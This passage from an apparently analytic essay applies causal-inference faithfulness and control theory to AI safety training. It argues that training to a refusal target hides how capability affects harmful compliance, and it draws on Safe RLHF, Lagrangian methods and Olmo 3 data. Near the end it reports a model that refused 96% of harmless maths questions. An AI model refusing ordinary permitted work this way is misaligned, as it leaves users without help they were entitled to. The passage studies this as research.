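Directly linked variables have correlations close to zero. The disturbance and the output have a correlation close to −1, although the disturbance affects the output only through a variable that is practically uncorrelated with both.

A short calculation explains all three figures. When r is 0, the first equation makes y proportional to the rate of change of u. Over a long enough run, a bounded quantity is uncorrelated with its own rate of change, because the average of u × du/dt is half the change in u² from start to end, divided by the length of the run. This average shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. So u and y are uncorrelated whatever the gain. Since d = y − u, the correlation between d and y equals the standard deviation of y divided by that of d. In Kennaway's run, d varied 23.2 times as much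 as y, so the correlation is 1/23.2, or 0.043. The same reasoning gives −0.999 for u and d.

Kennaway calls the violations robust because they don't require any parameter to match another. He adds that more data would not remove them, which is right for the first pair but not quite for the second. He treats the second pair's correlation of 0.043 as indistinguishable from zero because correlations between unrelated signals of this kind had a standard deviation of 0.023 in his simulations. But 0.043 is the true value, so a much longer run would show that it isn't zero, and only a better controller would reduce it.

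Someone who could measure every disturbance would find the hidden link easily, because with d held fixed, any change in u produces an equal change in y. In another simulation, Kennaway left a tenth of the disturbance's variance unmeasured. The sum of the output and the measured disturbances would have equalled y exactly if nothing had been missing, but its correlation with y was 0.13. The controller had made y so steady that the small unmeasured part was several times larger than the variation left in y.

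Measuring faster, as Andersen's timing example might suggest, isn't enough on its own either. Kennaway's simulation recorded a value every thousandth of a second, ten times faster than the controller's response, and the correlation between simultaneous values of the output and the controlled quantity was still zero. Fast measurements do show how each variable changes over time. In this system, the output's rate of change has a perfect negative correlation with the controlled quantity, so a researcher who thought to compare those two would find the connection.

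An experimenter can also look for a controller directly by changing something that ought to affect a quantity through a known physical mechanism. If the effect is much smaller than expected, a control system may be at work, and the next step is to find what changed to compensate. The disturbance has to be small and slow enough for the controller to handle. The results can be confusing if the experimenter doesn't suspect a controller. For example, a candle next to a thermostat makes the rest of the room colder, because the thermostat turns the heating down.

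### The Watt governor

Control systems contain a loop, since the output and the controlled quantity affect each other. The standard theory of causal graphs does not allow loops, so one could argue that control systems violate that rule rather than faithfulness. Weinberger avoids this objection by representing the loop over time, so that each variable affects only later ones.

His example is the governor that kept steam engines at a steady speed. The engine turns a spindle with two heavy balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms move a sleeve that partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. When it runs too slowly, the balls drop and the valve opens. Suppose the workload changes briefly at step 0 and the engine has settled by step 100. A chain of causes links the workload at step 0 to the speed at step 100 through every speed in between,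 but the two are uncorrelated.

Each step in the chain affects the next, but the effect fades along the chain. Weinberger concludes that the measure-zero argument does not apply to such cases, because there are no two paths whose strengths would have to match. Even a pendulum with friction behaves this way, since it ends up hanging straight down however someone pushed it. Strictly, a trace of the push can remain for a long time, so this is again near independence, but the trace soon becomes tiny. In Kennaway's controller, a sudden lasting change in the disturbance leaves an error that shrinks to less than 0.01% of its original size in a tenth of a second.

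The governor protects the engine only against temporary changes. If the workload rises permanently, the engine needs more steam, so the arms must settle at a different angle to let it in, and the engine runs at a different speed. Kennaway's first controller has no such lasting error, because its output keeps changing until the controlled quantity returns to its set value. So whether a cause and its effect look unrelated can depend on how long the cause lasts and how the controller is designed.

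Kennaway concludes that no method that needs faithfulness can work on control systems, which are everywhere in biology and social science. Weinberger, by contrast, thinks little goes wrong as long as researchers match the model to the time scale. For example, turning on an oven warms a thermostat-controlled room for a while but doesn't affect its temperature in the long run, so a long-run graph with no arrow from oven to temperature is correct. He also suggests that causal inference is possible only because so many small effects die out in this way, since otherwise everything would depend on everything else.

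Weinberger's answer is useful to someone who wants to know how the room behaves while the thermostat works. But someone deciding whether to disconnect the thermostat needs to know how much the oven heats the room without it, and the long-run graph does not show that.

### Effects that change sign

*When Dependence Disappears* (2026) describes another source of independence, in which the effect of one variable on another changes with the state of the whole system. It involves neither matched paths nor a controller. In the paper's toy example, an ecosystem alternates between collapse and recovery, and having more predators reduces prey growth in one phase and increases it in the other. If the system spends equal time in each phase, data pooled over many years will show almost no relationship between predator numbers and prey growth.

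In a linear model Y = aX + noise, the effect of X is the same in every state, so it can vanish only if a = 0. In a nonlinear system, the observed relationship is an average over states, weighted by how much time the system spends in each, so positive and negative effects can offset each other. According to the paper, exact cancellation is rare in nonlinear systems too, but near cancellation arises from the dynamics without fine-tuning.

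The toy example doesn't fully support this, because it still depends on a balance, now between the time spent in two phases rather than the strengths of two paths. If the effects are +1 and −1 and the split is 60 to 40 instead of 50 to 50, the average effect is 0.2, which would be detectable in a moderately large sample. The claim needs evidence from ecosystems or other real systems whose dynamics keep the split close to even, and the paper doesn't measure any.

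In the example, prey growth stays close to zero when there are few predators, but when there are many it is strongly positive in one phase and strongly negative in the other. Even if the correlation were zero, a researcher with no information about the phases could therefore still see the dependence by comparing the spread of growth rates at high and low predator numbers.

A separate theorem in *Causation Beyond Manipulation* covers long delays. A strongly mixing system gradually spreads any set of starting states over all the states it can reach, so its state now and its state much later become statistically independent. The paper pairs this with the butterfly effect. In a chaotic system, a tiny change now can make a large difference later, so the later state depends on the earlier one even though the two are statistically unrelated.

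Methods designed for such systems use the shape of their movement over time instead of correlations. Convergent cross mapping, for example, tests whether one variable had similar values at times when the other's recent history was similar. Critics have found that it can fail when the time series are short or noisy, or when a shared cycle such as the seasons drives both variables.

### Weinberger's defence of faithfulness

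In his 2017 paper, Weinberger tried to show that the road example and the biological ones were never real counterexamples. He uses his larger model, which has extra variables for the strengths of the effects. In the road example, one variable determines how much road improvement raises speeds, and another determines how many deaths the better roads prevent and how many deaths speeding causes. If these two variables are unrelated, the paths can cancel only by coincidence, so if the paths cancel for a reason, the variables must be correlated.

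Under the causal Markov condition, that correlation must have an explanation, which may be that one variable causes the other or that both have a common cause. Either way, something outside the triangle affects both speeding and deaths. In the road example, the danger of speeding affects deaths directly, and it also affects speeding because the planners consider it when deciding how many police to hire. The triangle of roads, speeding and deaths leaves out this common cause. Standard methods require researchers to include common causes, whatever they think about faithfulness.

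The remaining possibility is that the researcher has selected cases by a common effect of the two variables. Running warms the body, but it also causes sweating, which cools it. Animals in which the two effects were badly matched tended to die. Survival is therefore a common effect of the heating and cooling mechanisms, and a biologist who studies living animals mostly sees those in which the two matched. This is selection bias, and avoiding it is also part of standard research methods.

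Weinberger argues that faithfulness usually holds again once the missing variable is in the model. Suppose half of the cities hire enough police to cancel the effect of the roads, while the other half do nothing to offset it and have 4 extra deaths per unit of improvement. If both halves improve their roads by similar amounts, the average over all cities is 2 extra deaths per unit, and the correlation returns. The effects still cancel within the first half, but this doesn't violate faithfulness, which rules out only independences that hold at every value of the variables the researcher holds fixed. Here the independence holds at just one value of the planners' decision.

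So faithfulness would fail in the larger model only if the paths cancelled no matter what the planners decided. Weinberger proposes that researchers assume there are no such necessary cancellations unless they have evidence of one. This assumption can hold even if planners always succeed when they try, because they might not have tried.

The remaining cases are coincidental matches, which need not be improbable. Two coins that each land heads 90% of the time will usually both land heads, although neither affects the other. Weinberger doesn't claim that coincidental cancellations are rare, but he gives two reasons to prefer a faithful model. An unfaithful model leaves the match between the paths unexplained, and such matches normally have an explanation. A faithful model also predicts the independence from its arrows alone, while an unfaithful one fits it only after someone has chosen the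 right parameter values.

Cartwright had already asked why a theory that gets its predictions from the arrows alone should be more likely to be true than one that also uses the numbers. Weinberger grants that no one has shown that it is, but replies that a model deserves some credit for predicting a result without extra assumptions. He also accepts that this credit offers little reassurance in a field where cancellation is known to be common.

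The defence means that a researcher has to ask whether somebody was adjusting one effect in response to another, and whether unbalanced cases dropped out before anyone could observe them. These questions can often be answered, whereas the probability of an exact match usually can't be estimated. If the answer to both is no, the researcher has a better reason to treat a missing correlation as evidence of no effect than the measure-zero theorem provides.

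If the answer is yes, the defence helps only when the missing variable varies in the data. Weinberger acknowledges that faithfulness fails in the original population and that researchers often lack the variables they need. If every city in a study hired police to cancel the effect of its roads, the planners all made the same decision, so adding that decision to the model changes nothing. The data look the same as if roads had no effect on deaths. Other planning decisions were possible, but the data don't include any. Biologists have the same difficulty when animals that overheated died before anyone could study them.

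The defence also covers only matched paths. In 2023 Weinberger criticised his earlier graphs because they showed the planners' decision but not how it kept deaths at the target, and his graph of body temperature showed which animals survived but not how they stayed cool. With feedback, the planners don't need to know how dangerous speeding is, so the common cause that his first argument relied on may not exist. Instead, the graph has an arrow from deaths to police, with a delay while the city recruits. During that delay the roads are better and speeds are higher, but the new officers have not yet arrived, so figures from those months can show an effect that does not appear in the yearly totals.

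## What a refusal target does to the effect of capability

A city can bring road deaths back to their old level by hiring police until the figure is right, without knowing how dangerous speeding is. A developer who trains a model until it meets a target on a safety benchmark is in much the same position. The argument that this cancels the effect of capability has four premises:

1. With refusal training (T) held fixed, a more capable model complies with more of the harmful requests in the training benchmark (D).
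2. With capability (C) held fixed, more refusal training lowers the harmful compliance rate (R).
3. The developer measures R on D and adjusts refusal training until R equals a target, r*.
4. The target doesn't depend on capability.

If all four hold, capability has no net effect on R as measured on D, however large its direct effect is.

### The derivation

R depends on C and T, and under the target rule T depends on C. Whatever the model's capability, R ends up at r*. Since r* is a constant, the total change in R as C changes must be zero:

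∂R/∂C + (∂R/∂T)(dT/dC) = 0

The first term is the direct effect of capability. The second is the effect of the extra training that capability brings with it. Their sum is the net effect, and solving for the response of training gives

dT/dC = −(∂R/∂C)/(∂R/∂T)

The direct effect is positive and the effect of training is negative, so dT/dC is positive, meaning that stronger models get more refusal training. In the earlier linear notation, α = −γ/β, so γ + αβ = 0. According to the measure-zero argument, randomly chosen coefficients would almost never satisfy that equation. But the target rule makes it hold for any values of γ and β.

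The coefficients therefore don't vary independently, although Pearl and Woodward assumed that they do when they defended the measure-zero argument. If a new architecture makes γ larger, the developer will find that R is still too high after the usual amount of training and will train more, which makes α larger too.

The developer only needs to observe R, and doesn't have to measure capability, estimate a coefficient, or even believe that capability affects compliance. A control system works by sensing the quantity it controls, though Kennaway notes that people often suppose it senses each disturbance and calculates how to offset it. If it worked that way, the controlled quantity would be affected by every disturbance the system failed to sense and every error in its model of the environment. Sensing the quantity directly avoids both problems.

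The cancellation can occur whether the direct effect of capability is positive or negative. If capability made models safer, a developer who insisted on exactly 2% would give stronger models less refusal training, and the net effect would again be zero. But the target must be achievable. If refusal training stops working before R falls to r*, more training can't offset the rest of the direct effect, which will show up in the scores.

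### A worked example

Let the rate of harmful compliance be R = 10 + 4C − 2T, in percentage points, so that each unit of capability (C) adds 4 points and each unit of refusal training (T) removes 2. If the target is 2%, setting R to 2 gives T = 4 + 2C.

| Capability (C) | R before refusal training | Refusal training given (T) | Final R | R if T had stayed at 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14% | 6 | 2% | 2% |
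| 2 | 18% | 8 | 2% | 6% |
| 3 | 22% | 10 | 2% | 10% |
| 4 | 26% | 12 | 2% | 14% |
| 5 | 30% | 14 | 2% | 18% |

The formula T = 4 + 2C describes the result, but the developer never uses it. With the third model, the developer sees a rate of 22%, adds a unit of training, sees 20%, and continues until the rate reaches 2% after ten units. If capability added 6 points per unit and training removed 3, the same procedure would again produce five scores of 2%.

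A developer might instead try to calculate the right T in advance, but estimate that each unit of capability adds only 3 points. This developer would set T = 4 + 1.5C, and the five models would score 3%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 7%. A quarter of the direct effect would remain because the estimate was a quarter too low.

The cancellation doesn't require linear effects either. Suppose each unit of capability doubles R and each unit of training halves it, so that R = 8 × 2^(C − T). The developer then reaches 2% by setting T = C + 2. Without the extra training, the five models would score 2%, 4%, 8%, 16% and 32%.

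### Target rules as training algorithms

Some training methods apply a target rule automatically. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that score well with a reward model, a second model fitted to human ratings. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses two scoring models instead, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness. The cost is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. Training then maximises the average reward, subject to the average cost staying at or below a threshold the developer chooses.

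A penalty weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, enforces the threshold. After each step the algorithm estimates the model's average cost. If the cost is above the threshold, the weight rises and the next steps penalize harmful answers more. If it is below, the weight falls and helpfulness counts for more. After three rounds on a small model, Alpaca-7B, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%. By the third round the model was already safe enough that training mostly maintained harmlessness and improved helpfulness. This illustrates the rule, but it isn't evidence of cancellation across models, since all three rounds started from one base model and helpfulness is not the same as capability.

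Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, had already shown that this kind of update is a control system. At each step, the standard method increases the penalty weight by an amount proportional to the current excess over the cost limit. Kennaway's first controller works the same way. Stooke and colleagues treat the learning process as an unknown function, so the controller works without a model of how the penalty affects behaviour. They note that learning to earn more reward pushes costs up by an amount that can change during training, so the penalty has to adjust. Their experiments used simulated robots that had to reach a goal without touching hazards.

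Researchers still use this approach. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes an RLHF problem with a user-specified safety threshold and a multiplier that grows when the expected cost exceeds that threshold. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against cost while the model generates text, without changing its weights. We could not learn anything about refusal training from a flat score for that system, because the underlying model would be as compliant as before.

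These algorithms control an average cost, which is related to R but not the same. Suppose the threshold is −3, as it was in the last two rounds of Safe RLHF. Ten answers with a cost of −3 each meet it, and none is harmful. Nine answers at −4 and one at +6 also average −3, but one in ten is harmful. If stronger models gave fewer but worse harmful answers, R would fall while the average cost stayed fixed. The effect of capability is therefore guaranteed to cancel only in the quantity that the developer holds fixed.

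### Missing the target

No developer hits a target exactly, so the final rate is R = r* + e, where e is the stopping error. If e is unrelated to capability, R is still uncorrelated with C, because only e makes R vary. For example, final rates of 2.5%, 1.5%, 2%, 1.5% and 2.5% for the five models have zero correlation with capability. In a real sample of five, the correlation would differ from zero by chance, as with any two unrelated variables.

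The training method can cause stopping error. Stooke and colleagues found that the standard multiplier often overshoots. Costs rise and fall, and the penalty follows with a lag, so the final cost depends on where in the cycle training stops. The researchers reduced these swings by adding terms that respond to how far costs currently exceed the limit and how fast they are rising.

Because the developer keeps measuring, Steel's homogeneity condition matters only for influences on R that appear after the last measurement. These influences, such as a later change to the model, make the results vary.

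A developer may also aim below the threshold on purpose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) states that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint, and proposes a method that provides one. Any such guarantee requires a margin below the threshold. A developer who tests a random sample of 500 prompts can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2% only if at most four answers are harmful, a measured rate of 0.8%. The margin depends on the number of prompts, not on capability, so it lowers all five scores together.

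The correlation returns if the error depends on capability. For example, stronger models may take longer to train and so more often be released before they reach the target.

### One-sided targets

Most safety thresholds set only an upper limit on harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average harm score is above the threshold. A model already below the threshold gets no correction.

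Suppose every model in the worked example gets a standard 6 units of refusal training, and the developer adds more only if R is above a ceiling of 8%. After the standard training, the rates are 2%, 6%, 10%, 14% and 18%. Additional training brings the last three down to 8%, so the final rates are 2%, 6%, 8%, 8% and 8%. The correlation between capability and R is 0.85 across all five models, but R doesn't vary among the three strongest.

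Because the direct effect is positive, the uncorrected models will tend to be the weaker ones. As a developer's models improve, more of them start above the ceiling, so the cancellation applies to more of them. A researcher who looked only at recent models could find no correlation even though one existed across the whole series.

The average cost of some uncorrected models may also rise to the threshold. In Safe RLHF, the penalty weakens when average cost is below the threshold, while training for helpfulness continues. If answers that are more harmful earn more reward, the cost will rise until the penalty becomes strong enough to stop it. Whether this happens depends on how much training remains and on whether helpfulness and harmlessness conflict for that model.

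### Targets that change with capability

If r* varies with C, the net effect of capability on R equals the slope of r* with respect to C. A developer who thinks that harmful answers from stronger models are more dangerous might set targets of 2.5%, 2%, 1.5%, 1% and 0.5% for the five models, from weakest to strongest. Capability would then have a perfect negative correlation with R, although its direct effect would still be to raise R by 4 points per unit. Faithfulness would hold, but anyone who took the correlation for the direct effect would get its sign wrong.

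Pooling models from several developers makes this easier to miss. If one developer trains to a target of 1% and another to 4%, R will differ between them but stay uncorrelated with capability as long as their models are equally capable on average. If the stricter developer also builds more capable models, R will fall with capability in the pooled data, even though it is flat within each developer's models.

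### Trade-off rules

Refusal training has costs, such as computing time and the harmless requests that a more cautious model refuses. Instead of a fixed target, a developer might train until a further reduction in harmful compliance is no longer worth what it costs. Let R = r₀ + aC − bT, and suppose the developer chooses T to minimise

R²/2 + kT²/2

where k is the cost of training relative to harm. The squares mean that each extra point of R, or unit of T, matters more than the last. One more unit of training lowers R by b, which is worth bR, and it costs kT. The developer stops when these are equal, at T = (b/k)R. Substituting this into the equation for R gives

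R = k(r₀ + aC)/(b² + k)

so R rises by ak/(b² + k) for each unit of capability. This is smaller than the direct effect, a, but never zero while k is positive.

With the numbers from the worked example (r₀ = 10, a = 4 and b = 2), the slope is 0.8 points per unit of capability when k = 1 and about 0.1 when k = 0.1.

| Capability (C) | R under a 2% target | R under a trade-off, k = 1 | R under a trade-off, k = 0.1 |
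| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 2.8% | 0.34% |
| 2 | 2% | 3.6% | 0.44% |
| 3 | 2% | 4.4% | 0.54% |
| 4 | 2% | 5.2% | 0.63% |
| 5 | 2% | 6.0% | 0.73% |

Under this trade-off rule, the developer offsets only part of the direct effect, 80% when k = 1 and almost 98% when k = 0.1. On a 500-prompt benchmark, the margin of error at k = 1 is about 2.5 points, so the 3.2-point difference between the weakest and strongest models would be just large enough to detect. At k = 0.1, the margin is about 0.9 points and the difference is only 0.4, so the result would count as a near cancellation. However, rates this close to zero would look fairly flat in any case.

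The rule T = (b/k)R makes training proportional to the harm that remains. Kennaway also simulated this kind of controller, whose output is proportional to the error. Like the Watt governor, it leaves a lasting error when a disturbance lasts. This error shrinks as the controller responds more strongly, until an experimenter can't distinguish it from zero.

If k also changes with capability, R may not rise. A developer who cares more about harm from stronger models might act as if k were 1 for the weakest model and 0.1 for the strongest. The models' rates would then be 2.8% and 0.73%, so R would fall.

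Dai and colleagues compared their adjustable multiplier with seven weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100, that each stayed fixed throughout training. The highest and lowest weights improved one objective but worsened the other, and the moderate ones still did worse than the adjustable multiplier.

Some fixed penalties behave differently from the quadratic one. Pandit and colleagues use a penalty that is zero up to the threshold and then rises in a straight line. Suppose a developer in the worked example minimizes the sum of a penalty of 5 for every percentage point above 2% and a training term of T²/2. While R is above 2%, another unit of training lowers R by 2 points, which reduces the penalty by 10 and increases the training term by about T. The developer therefore trains until R reaches 2% or T reaches 10, whichever happens first. The five models score 2%, 2%, 2%, 6% and 10%. Training exactly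 cancels the effect of capability across the first three models, after which R rises by the full 4 points per unit of capability. A penalty of 7 or more per point would hold all five at 2%.

Pandit and colleagues prove that if the penalty weight is large enough relative to the largest possible reward, the average harm score exceeds the threshold by no more than a chosen amount. In practice they use a moderate weight, so the guarantee may not apply. An adjustable multiplier can also be too small. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* caps the multiplier at a maximum value, and a model that needed a larger one would end up above the threshold.

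### Recovering the direct effect when training is set in advance

A researcher who knows C, T and R for many models can try to measure the direct effect of capability by comparing models that differ in capability but had equal refusal training. Whether this works depends on how the developer chose T.

Take a developer who sets T in advance from a capability score and happens to have the right formula. In practice the amounts vary a little, perhaps because some training data arrives late. Call this variation v, and let w stand for every other difference between models that affects compliance, such as what text they learned from. If C, v and w are unrelated to one another, then

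T = 4 + 2C + v

R = 10 + 4C − 2T + w = 2 − 2v + w

C has dropped out of R, so the two are uncorrelated. But fitting R to C and T together adjusts for T and gives the correct coefficients of 4 and −2. For example, suppose two models each got 10 units of training and have w = 0. One has C = 3 and got the planned amount, while the other has C = 4 and got 2 units less than planned. Their rates are 2% and 6%, and the 4-point difference is the direct effect of C. The accidental variation in T makes this comparison possible.

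### Recovering the direct effect when training follows feedback

A developer who trains until R reaches the target also responds to w, without knowing what it is. The final rate is R = 2 + e, and the amount of training that produces it is

T = 4 + 2C + (w − e)/2

Two models again have 10 units of training each, this time with no stopping error. One has C = 3 and w = 0. The other has C = 4, so it could have reached the target with the same training only if something else made it less compliant, which here means w = −4. Both have a rate of 2%. The researcher finds no difference at equal T and may conclude that capability has no direct effect.

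With some stopping error, adjusting for T recovers part of the effect. Once C and T are known, so is the difference w − e, which equals 2T − 8 − 4C. The researcher sees this difference but not how it divides between w and e. If both are normally distributed with mean zero and unrelated to each other and to C, the best guess for e is −s(w − e), where

s = σe²/(σe² + σw²)

and σe and σw are the standard deviations of e and w. The expected rate is therefore

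R = 2 + 8s + 4sC − 2sT

Both coefficients shrink by the factor s. The true direct effect in the following table is always 4.

| Stopping error (σe) | Other model differences (σw) | s | Estimated direct effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

The more precisely a developer hits the refusal target, the less of capability's direct effect the researcher recovers. Studying more models would not help, because the estimate would still converge on the reduced effect.

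Refusal training also starts to look useless. In the last row of the table, if the models are spread evenly over capabilities 1 to 5, the correlation between T and R is only −0.08. A researcher would need over 500 models for a correlation of that size to be statistically significant. Walters described the same problem for money and income, and Peston (1972) credits Kareken and Solow with the point too.

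The derivation suggests one way to avoid the shrinkage, because the direct effect equals −(∂R/∂T)(dT/dC) and the two factors can be estimated separately. Under feedback, T still rises by 2 units on average for each unit of capability, and fitting T to C alone gives that figure correctly. The developer can estimate ∂R/∂T by measuring how R falls as a single model trains. In the example, R falls by 2 points per unit of T, so the direct effect is 2 × 2 = 4 points per unit of capability. An outside researcher would need the developer's records to use this method.

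### How the data can suggest C → T ← R

When the developer sets training in advance, the independences are the same as in the pill example, so the false graph C → T ← R also fits the data.

In the false graph, capability and harmful compliance are unrelated, and both influence how much refusal training a model gets. But among models of the same capability, those with more training have lower final rates of harmful compliance, so the graph would require developers to train more in response to low rates. A safety team would more plausibly give extra training to capable models and to badly behaved ones. The order of events also rules out the graph, because the training comes before the final rate. A person would probably notice both problems, but an algorithm that uses only independences can't detect either.

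With feedback, the false graph is closer to the truth. *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* (Blom and Mooij, 2021) studies quantities that respond briefly to a lasting change and then return to their old value. One example is the outflow from a bath with a running tap and an open drain. Widening the drain makes water flow out faster at first, but the water level then drops, which reduces the pressure until the outflow again equals the inflow. Once the bath has settled, the outflow doesn't depend on the size of the drain, whatever the other quantities are. The water level still depends on it, just as T depends on capability when R does not.

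Blom and Mooij use a procedure that finds the order in which the equations of a settled system determine its variables. Applied to the developer, it starts with R, because the target and the stopping error determine R without reference to anything else. T comes next, as whatever amount of training produces that R in a model of that capability:

T = 5 + 2C − R/2 + w/2

The arrows therefore run from C and R into T (C → T ← R). This graph correctly describes finished models under a working target rule, and the negative sign now makes sense because a lower final rate takes more training. But the graph gives the wrong prediction for what would happen if someone set T by hand. It has no arrow from T to R, yet adding a unit of training without letting the developer readjust would lower R by 2 points.

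Mistakes of this sort may already have occurred in biology. Algorithms that search for causal graphs have sometimes found arrows between signalling proteins that point the opposite way from what biologists expect. Blom and Mooij show that such feedback could explain these reversals, although they don't claim that their model of the proteins is realistic. Measurement error is another possible explanation.

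A researcher can also recover the direct effect under feedback from the equation for T. Since w is unrelated to C and R, fitting T to C and R gives the correct coefficients of 2 and −1/2. Half a unit of training therefore changes R by 1 point, so a full unit changes it by 2, and the direct effect is again 2 × 2 = 4. This works only if the differences in R are real. If some come from an unreliable judge, the estimate will be too high.

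The same calculation, fitting T to C and R, is right when the developer uses feedback but gives too high a direct effect when the developer sets training in advance. If v has a standard deviation of 1 and w a standard deviation of 2, it gives 8 instead of 4. Fitting R to C and T gives the correct effect in that case, but too low an effect under feedback. Both ways of choosing T produce the same pattern of independences, so the researcher can't tell from the data which calculation to use and has to find out how the developer decided when to stop.

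## Whether developers train to a fixed refusal target

The right calculation depends on how a developer decides when to stop training. Several documents from 2025 and 2026 describe that decision. They show developers watching refusal scores closely and trying to correct bad results, but there is little sign that any developer trains until harmful compliance reaches a fixed level.

### Four uses of a benchmark

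A developer can do four things with a safety benchmark:

- train on its prompts
- train on similar prompts
- use its score to choose training data, pick a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) or decide when to stop
- report its score and do nothing else with it

Training on a benchmark's prompts, or on similar ones, lowers harmful compliance. But a model's capability affects how much of this training it gets only if developers check a score and adjust the training in response, so the target rule applies only where they do this.

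In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), researchers trained Google's Gemma models to resist jailbreaks. They built the training data from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and then used HarmBench scores to choose between the trained models.

Some benchmarks, such as WildJailbreak, come with their own training set, which makes it easy to train on similar prompts. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Qwen's developers trained a small model on harmful prompts from the WildJailbreak training set and tested it on 2,000 others from the evaluation set. They kept only the training prompts that drew both safe and unsafe answers in eight attempts. A model that already refuses reliably therefore gets fewer of these prompts, so the amount of training depends on the model's behaviour even though nobody has set a target.

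*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the fullest account. The institute publishes its training data and intermediate checkpoints as well as its finished models. The model's developers also trained on WildJailbreak and tested on the matching evaluation set. They removed training examples that shared too many eight-word sequences with a test prompt. They ran six safety benchmarks during development and kept four others unseen until the end. An earlier report from the same institute, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), had urged all developers to keep some tests unseen and to state which scores they monitored.

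### The XSTest case

XSTest tests whether a model refuses too much. It includes 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as questions about how to kill a Python process. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used all 250 for training. They first trained the model to represent these prompts differently from harmful ones, then gave it ordinary refusal training. They describe their XSTest results as in-distribution because the test overlaps with the training data.

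Their three models answered 98%, 93% and 93% of the XSTest prompts, but only 83%, 71% and 85% of similar prompts from OR-Bench, which they hadn't trained on. Training on XSTest explains only part of this gap. The extra stage of training on XSTest narrowed the gap in the two larger models, because it raised their OR-Bench scores by more than their XSTest scores. It widened the gap only in the smallest model, from 1 point to 15.

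The same paper contains a small example of a target rule. For a fair comparison with SCANS, an older method that alters a model's internal activations to make it refuse more or less, Lu and colleagues tuned its strength to make its safety comparable to that of the other methods. They used strengths of 1.0, 3.0 and 0.1 in the three models. On the smallest model, SCANS still fell short, giving safe responses to 65% of harmful prompts, while the other methods gave 72% to 81%. The target also differed between models because it was whatever the other methods had achieved. SCANS's safe-response rates were 65%, 94% and 88% in the three models, so even deliberate matching did not keep safety constant across them.

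How a benchmark is used depends on the developer, as these three projects show:

| Benchmark | Lu and colleagues | *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* | *Olmo 3* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XSTest | Trained on | Reported | Guided choices |
| OR-Bench | Reported | Guided choices | Not used |
| HarmBench | Not used | Trained on and guided choices | Guided choices |
| WildJailbreak | Not used | Reported | Trained on similar prompts and guided choices |

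### Refusal training in Olmo 3

Olmo 3's developers picked checkpoints by scores on 17 measures, only one of which was safety, and then by asking the models informal questions. Their description of this process gives no minimum safety score.

The developers of Olmo 3 Think, the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before answering, didn't give the stronger model more refusal training. In the first stage of post-training, the model with 7 billion parameters got 89,642 safety prompts and the one with 32 billion got 86,224.

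This makes the pair a rough test of the direct effect of capability, because the two models had almost equal refusal training. After it, the larger model did worse on four of the five development tests that use harmful prompts. Two of the differences are larger than the margin of error. The larger model refused 17.6% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts, compared with 23.4% for the smaller one, and responded safely to 86.3% of the WildGuard prompts, compared with 90.2%. This is some evidence that capability directly increases harmful compliance, though the models' learning rates and batch sizes also differed.

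The developers later extended the larger model's reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300, stopping because they ran out of computing resources, and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. The model's average score on the six development safety tests rose from 68.8 to 83.6. The training data for this stage had no safety category, although some of its chat prompts came from an older collection that may have included safety prompts. In *Olmo 3*, the developers discuss gains in mathematics, reasoning and instruction following and call most other results largely unchanged. If they had been aiming at a safety target, they would probably have commented on a rise of nearly 15 points.

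Outside tests also show harmful compliance falling and rising during training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) covers twelve checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model. On SORRY-Bench, the rate of unsafe answers was 39.0% before post-training. Think ended at 7.6%. Instruct, the version that answers directly, was at 3.0% after its first stage. Its rate rose in the next stage, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and ended at 3.9%. SORRY-Bench wasn't one of the development tests, so the developers had no score on it to respond to.

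The institute's next model had a new architecture. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) acknowledges that the developers had not considered how the change affected safety.

### The cost of refusing harmless requests

A developer who cared only about harmful compliance could train a model to refuse almost everything. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, came close to this. They took a version of Llama 3 whose refusals others had removed, and trained it on refusals to harmful requests together with ordinary harmless examples. On three benchmarks, the share of harmful requests it didn't refuse fell from between 80% and 86% to below 2%. But the model also refused 96% of the school mathematics questions in GSM-8K.

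They then replaced the harmless examples with 248 prompts made by removing the harmful part of each harmful training request. Refusals of mathematics problems fell to 1%, while the model failed to refuse between 2% and 8% of harmful requests. Their training objective gives a weight of α to refusing harmful requests and 1 − α to answering harmless ones, so it sets a trade-off between the two rather than a fixed refusal rate.

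Developers often combine the two aims in one score. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* selects models by the harmonic mean of their scores on HarmBench and OR-Bench, which is high only if both scores are high. Suppose one model handles 98% of harmful prompts safely and answers 60% of harmless ones, while another has rates of 90% and 85%. The harmonic means are 74% and 87%, so the second model would be chosen even though its harmful compliance rate is five times as high.

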